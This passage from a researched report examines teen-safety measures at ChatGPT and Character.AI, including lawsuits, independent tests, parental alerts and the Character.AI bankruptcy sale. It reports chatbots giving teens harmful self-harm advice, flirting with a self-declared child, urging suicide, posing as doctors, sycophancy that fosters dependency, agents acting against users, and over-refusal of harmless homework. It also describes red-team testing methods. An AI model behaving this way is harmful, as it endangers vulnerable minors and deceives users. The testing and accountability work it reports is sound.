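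These rules address the human mannerisms that plaintiffs in both *Garcia* and the California cases blamed. OpenAI did less about memory and round-the-clock availability, which the California plaintiffs also blamed. It leaves families to switch off memory and restrict availability. Teenagers can also make ChatGPT's style warmer, friendlier and more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky pointed out that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about its own nature.

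OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access to AI because it helps them learn, especially those with nobody at home to help with homework. That argument is stronger for ChatGPT than it was for Character.AI, which could end open-ended chat for minors and still offer them stories and videos. People do nearly everything in ChatGPT through conversation, so a similar ban would also take away homework help and give teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age. But letting teenagers stay means relying on the safeguards to work in every conversation, a risk that a ban removes for those it actually keeps out.

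### The plan for erotic content

OpenAI also wanted age prediction so that it could "treat adults like adults" (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). It could relax its rules for adults only if it could tell them apart from minors. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. After a backlash, he said that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police" and that it would still put safety ahead of privacy for teenagers, Fortune (2025) reported.

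The plan made age-prediction errors more serious, because a minor mistaken for an adult could have reached sexual content. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan. One member, citing people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the company wanted to wait for long-term research. In August 2026 OpenAI described an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content in ChatGPT. The adult mode still had no launch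 date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

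## How well do the protections work, and what keeps them in place?

Independent testers have found that some of the new protections work and others often fail. ChatGPT refuses explicit sexual role-play with teenagers, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts on newly linked teen accounts, the parents' accounts received no alerts. There is much less evidence about Character.AI since it ended open-ended chat for minors. Most of the testers posed as children or teenagers, and none of them measured whether real teenagers came to less harm. State attorneys general want courts to impose firmer obligations on both companies.

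### Tests from before the changes

In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of ChatGPT. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one discussing self-harm and suicide, another eating disorders and the third substance abuse. Each had a script of 20 prompts, according to Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025). The group then repeated its questions many times and classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous, Global News reported.

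Journalists at the Associated Press reviewed over three hours of these conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned the user against the behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised advice on it. This weakens OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, because a referral and a harmful answer can appear in the same conversation.

Character.AI's early protections were also easy to get past. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, published before the ban, reported that testers had easily circumvented the app's guardrails for teenagers. In October 2025, a reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a Character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it continued to flirt with her. Fortune reported that this Character had had more than 3,000 conversations before the company removed it.

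Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes a restriction that did hold. Reporters using accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds could not open Characters based on real people, *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, but they could open them all with an adult account. The company could therefore enforce an age limit, but only on teenagers who gave their real age.

### ChatGPT after the parental controls

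OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Two months later, the Family Online Safety Institute tried them with a simulated teen account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the institute found weak age assurance, delays before restrictions took effect, exposure to risky content and purchases within chats. OpenAI still warns that new settings may not apply immediately and that some affect only new conversations, so a parent who tightens the settings because of a worrying conversation may not change that conversation.

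Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced the controls. It rated the product "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support, according to Torney and Radesky.

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin examined the alerts more closely in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They used an AI model to write prompts in a child's voice on seven kinds of risk, from physical harm to fraud. Software reworded each prompt up to 15 times to try to draw out an inappropriate answer. People then entered selected prompts in ChatGPT through a child's account with the controls on, and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

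Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health produced alerts only sometimes, and prompts about privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none. OpenAI had designed the alerts for signs of self-harm, so it broke no promise by not sending them for fraud. The missed alerts for physical harm are more worrying, but that category is broader than self-harm, so the results don't show how often alerts fail when a teenager is suicidal.

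The same study partly supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models are safer. The current version of ChatGPT gave fewer inappropriate answers than GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It also refused some harmless questions, including homework on anatomy and advice on avoiding hackers. These results don't show how often real teenagers would meet these problems, because the researchers refined their prompts to provoke bad answers and did not use children's actual chats.

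A more basic gap in age assurance was that chatbots often misjudged a child's age when the child didn't state it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT and four other chatbots, run between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers sent messages written as if by children aged 5 to 11 and compared the replies with those to teenagers and adults. When a message stated the child's age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. With indirect clues, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on.

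All five services had policies against users under 13, except for parent-supervised accounts at Google, but none blocked the children. Some chatbots insisted that the user was not a child while replying in childish language. The study did not test whether OpenAI's then-new age prediction recognises teenagers. But it showed that a chatbot could work out a child's age from a conversation while the company running it did nothing with the information.

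### ChatGPT for Teens

The most direct test of OpenAI's current protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's researchers updated on 7 October 2026. The researchers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before the teen mode launched in August and some after. They rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version.

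The refusals of explicit sexual role-play worked, but the parental alerts did not work as the testers expected. The alerts were meant to catch explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the testers received none when they had such conversations on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. That is too few accounts to estimate a failure rate for all families, and the result may not apply to older accounts.

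Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026) relayed further findings from TechCrunch. The teen mode had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking, but it still invited users to stay in the chat, even during a crisis. Its responses to young people in crisis failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense Media treats as red lines. The researchers also said some protections had worsened since launch.

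OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. This may have some merit, because the decision to alert a parent is made by human reviewers, who may respond differently to a new account with staged messages than to a teenager with a long history. But a parent who has just linked an account is in much the same position as the testers. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing figures on its alerts.

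### Kentucky's suit and Character.AI after the ban

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January 2026, six weeks after the company's deadline for ending teenagers' open-ended chats. Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI marketed its app as harmless entertainment and called children's safety a "top priority" while knowing the risks. It argues that the founders had learned of those risks at Google. It also quotes an April 2023 interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer said he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

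Kentucky alleges in its complaint that the ban left children exposed because they could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, and could use Stories to set up explicit, romantic and violent scenes between Characters. The company's planned age checks should catch at least some false birthdates. Megan Garcia was sceptical from the start, calling the plan "meaningless without transparency" about how the company would carry it out, Bloomberg Government reported.

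In October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general disclosed parts of the complaint that the public version had left out. They describe conversations from 2025 in which Characters allegedly encouraged self-harm and dangerous weight loss. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report a Character that had mocked them over mental illness and urged them to end their life. If that account is accurate, the company had a direct warning seven months before it announced the ban. The state says some of the users were children but does not give their ages in these examples, so it is unclear which users the ban would have protected.

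Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour and could not. By then the company had added tools for responding to self-harm and crises, and the result is consistent with those tools working. But this was one reporter's informal test, and Oberoi did not give the number of prompts or the age on the account. Users have also made so many different Characters that safe replies from a few are weak evidence about the others.

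In 2026, Character.AI set out plans to monitor conversations more closely, let users block one another, and direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to support, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

### The states and the sale of Character.AI

Two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that any sale would have to address children's safety and users' privacy. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) dates their notice to 14 October 2026. The notice reserved the states' right to object later but was not a lawsuit, and only Kentucky had sued Character.AI by then.

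The attorneys general argued that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary. They said teenagers could circumvent the limits and a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). According to the notice, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the ban applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, did not cover Stories, and "could be rolled back at any time".

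Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia sued. They said they had found possible violations involving Characters that posed as licensed professionals, children's exposure to sexual and violent content, weak age assurance and misleading claims about safety. They had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before the bankruptcy. Pennsylvania's medical board had also brought an action in May 2026 over a Character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

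The states wanted a buyer to check ages by more than a declared birthdate, restrict minors' open-ended chats, provide crisis safeguards and remove Characters that posed as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted to bar it from training models on users' chats beyond what the users or their parents had validly agreed to. These terms would keep the ban's main restriction and add protections for adults.

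By 24 November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general and formally opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The opening bidder's proposed agreement did not require it to keep existing privacy protections. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reported that the agreement also covered internal risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. A buyer could therefore acquire a record of which users seemed vulnerable without being obliged to protect them.

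The company later promised to leave out minors' data, but the states had already warned that it had probably recorded many children's chats as coming from adults, because it lacked adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025.

### The states' case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had knowingly released an unsafe product, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each sued in its own courts. Courts in nine states, including Florida, may now consider many of the same claims.

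The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the complaints cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the reinforcement of delusions. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. Separately, they say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and without doing enough to find out which users were children. The day before, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action in federal court over children's data.

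A state alleging deception avoids some of the difficulty the Raines face in proving causation, because it can focus on whether what OpenAI told customers was true. Common Sense Media's test of the alerts could therefore matter more in the states' cases than in the Raines'. OpenAI advertised parental notifications, and testers say they received none in conversations that should have triggered them. OpenAI can answer that it had warned parents the alerts might miss some cases.

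The new controls do not end these suits. Some of the conduct the states describe, including the sycophancy of certain models, predates the controls, and later improvements cannot undo any harm it caused. The states also complain that users can easily get round some of the guardrails. Their most recent examples concern AI agents that allegedly acted against users' intentions or committed computer crimes, and have little to do with teenagers. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested such agents.

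### What the law requires

The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that have "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. Figueira and colleagues argue that a child who states their age in a chat gives the service that knowledge. Some state laws also cover companies that wilfully disregard a user's age.

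On that reading, a chatbot company risks breaking federal law if it lets a user who says they are nine keep chatting. The Federal Trade Commission has brought similar cases against other platforms. In 2019 and 2024 it alleged that TikTok knew it had millions of child users and kept collecting their data. But the law would not have applied to Sewell at 14 or Adam at 16. It also governs data collection and does not regulate how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal child.

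The commission's 2025 inquiry covered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, but did not impose safety rules. In February 2026, Figueira and colleagues wrote that proposals for age restrictions, parental controls and independent safety audits were still going through the legislative process.

The 42 attorneys general argue that nobody can take over Character.AI without the safeguards that general consumer-protection law and some states' companion-chatbot laws require. But most of them had signed the October notice, which called the ban on open-ended chat voluntary, so they evidently did not think existing law required the company to keep teenagers out of those chats altogether.

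Courts can make such measures binding on a particular company. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots, TechRepublic reported. The states suing OpenAI could seek similar orders or negotiate them in a settlement. The bankruptcy court offers a quicker route for Character.AI, because the judge could make the states' conditions part of the sale.
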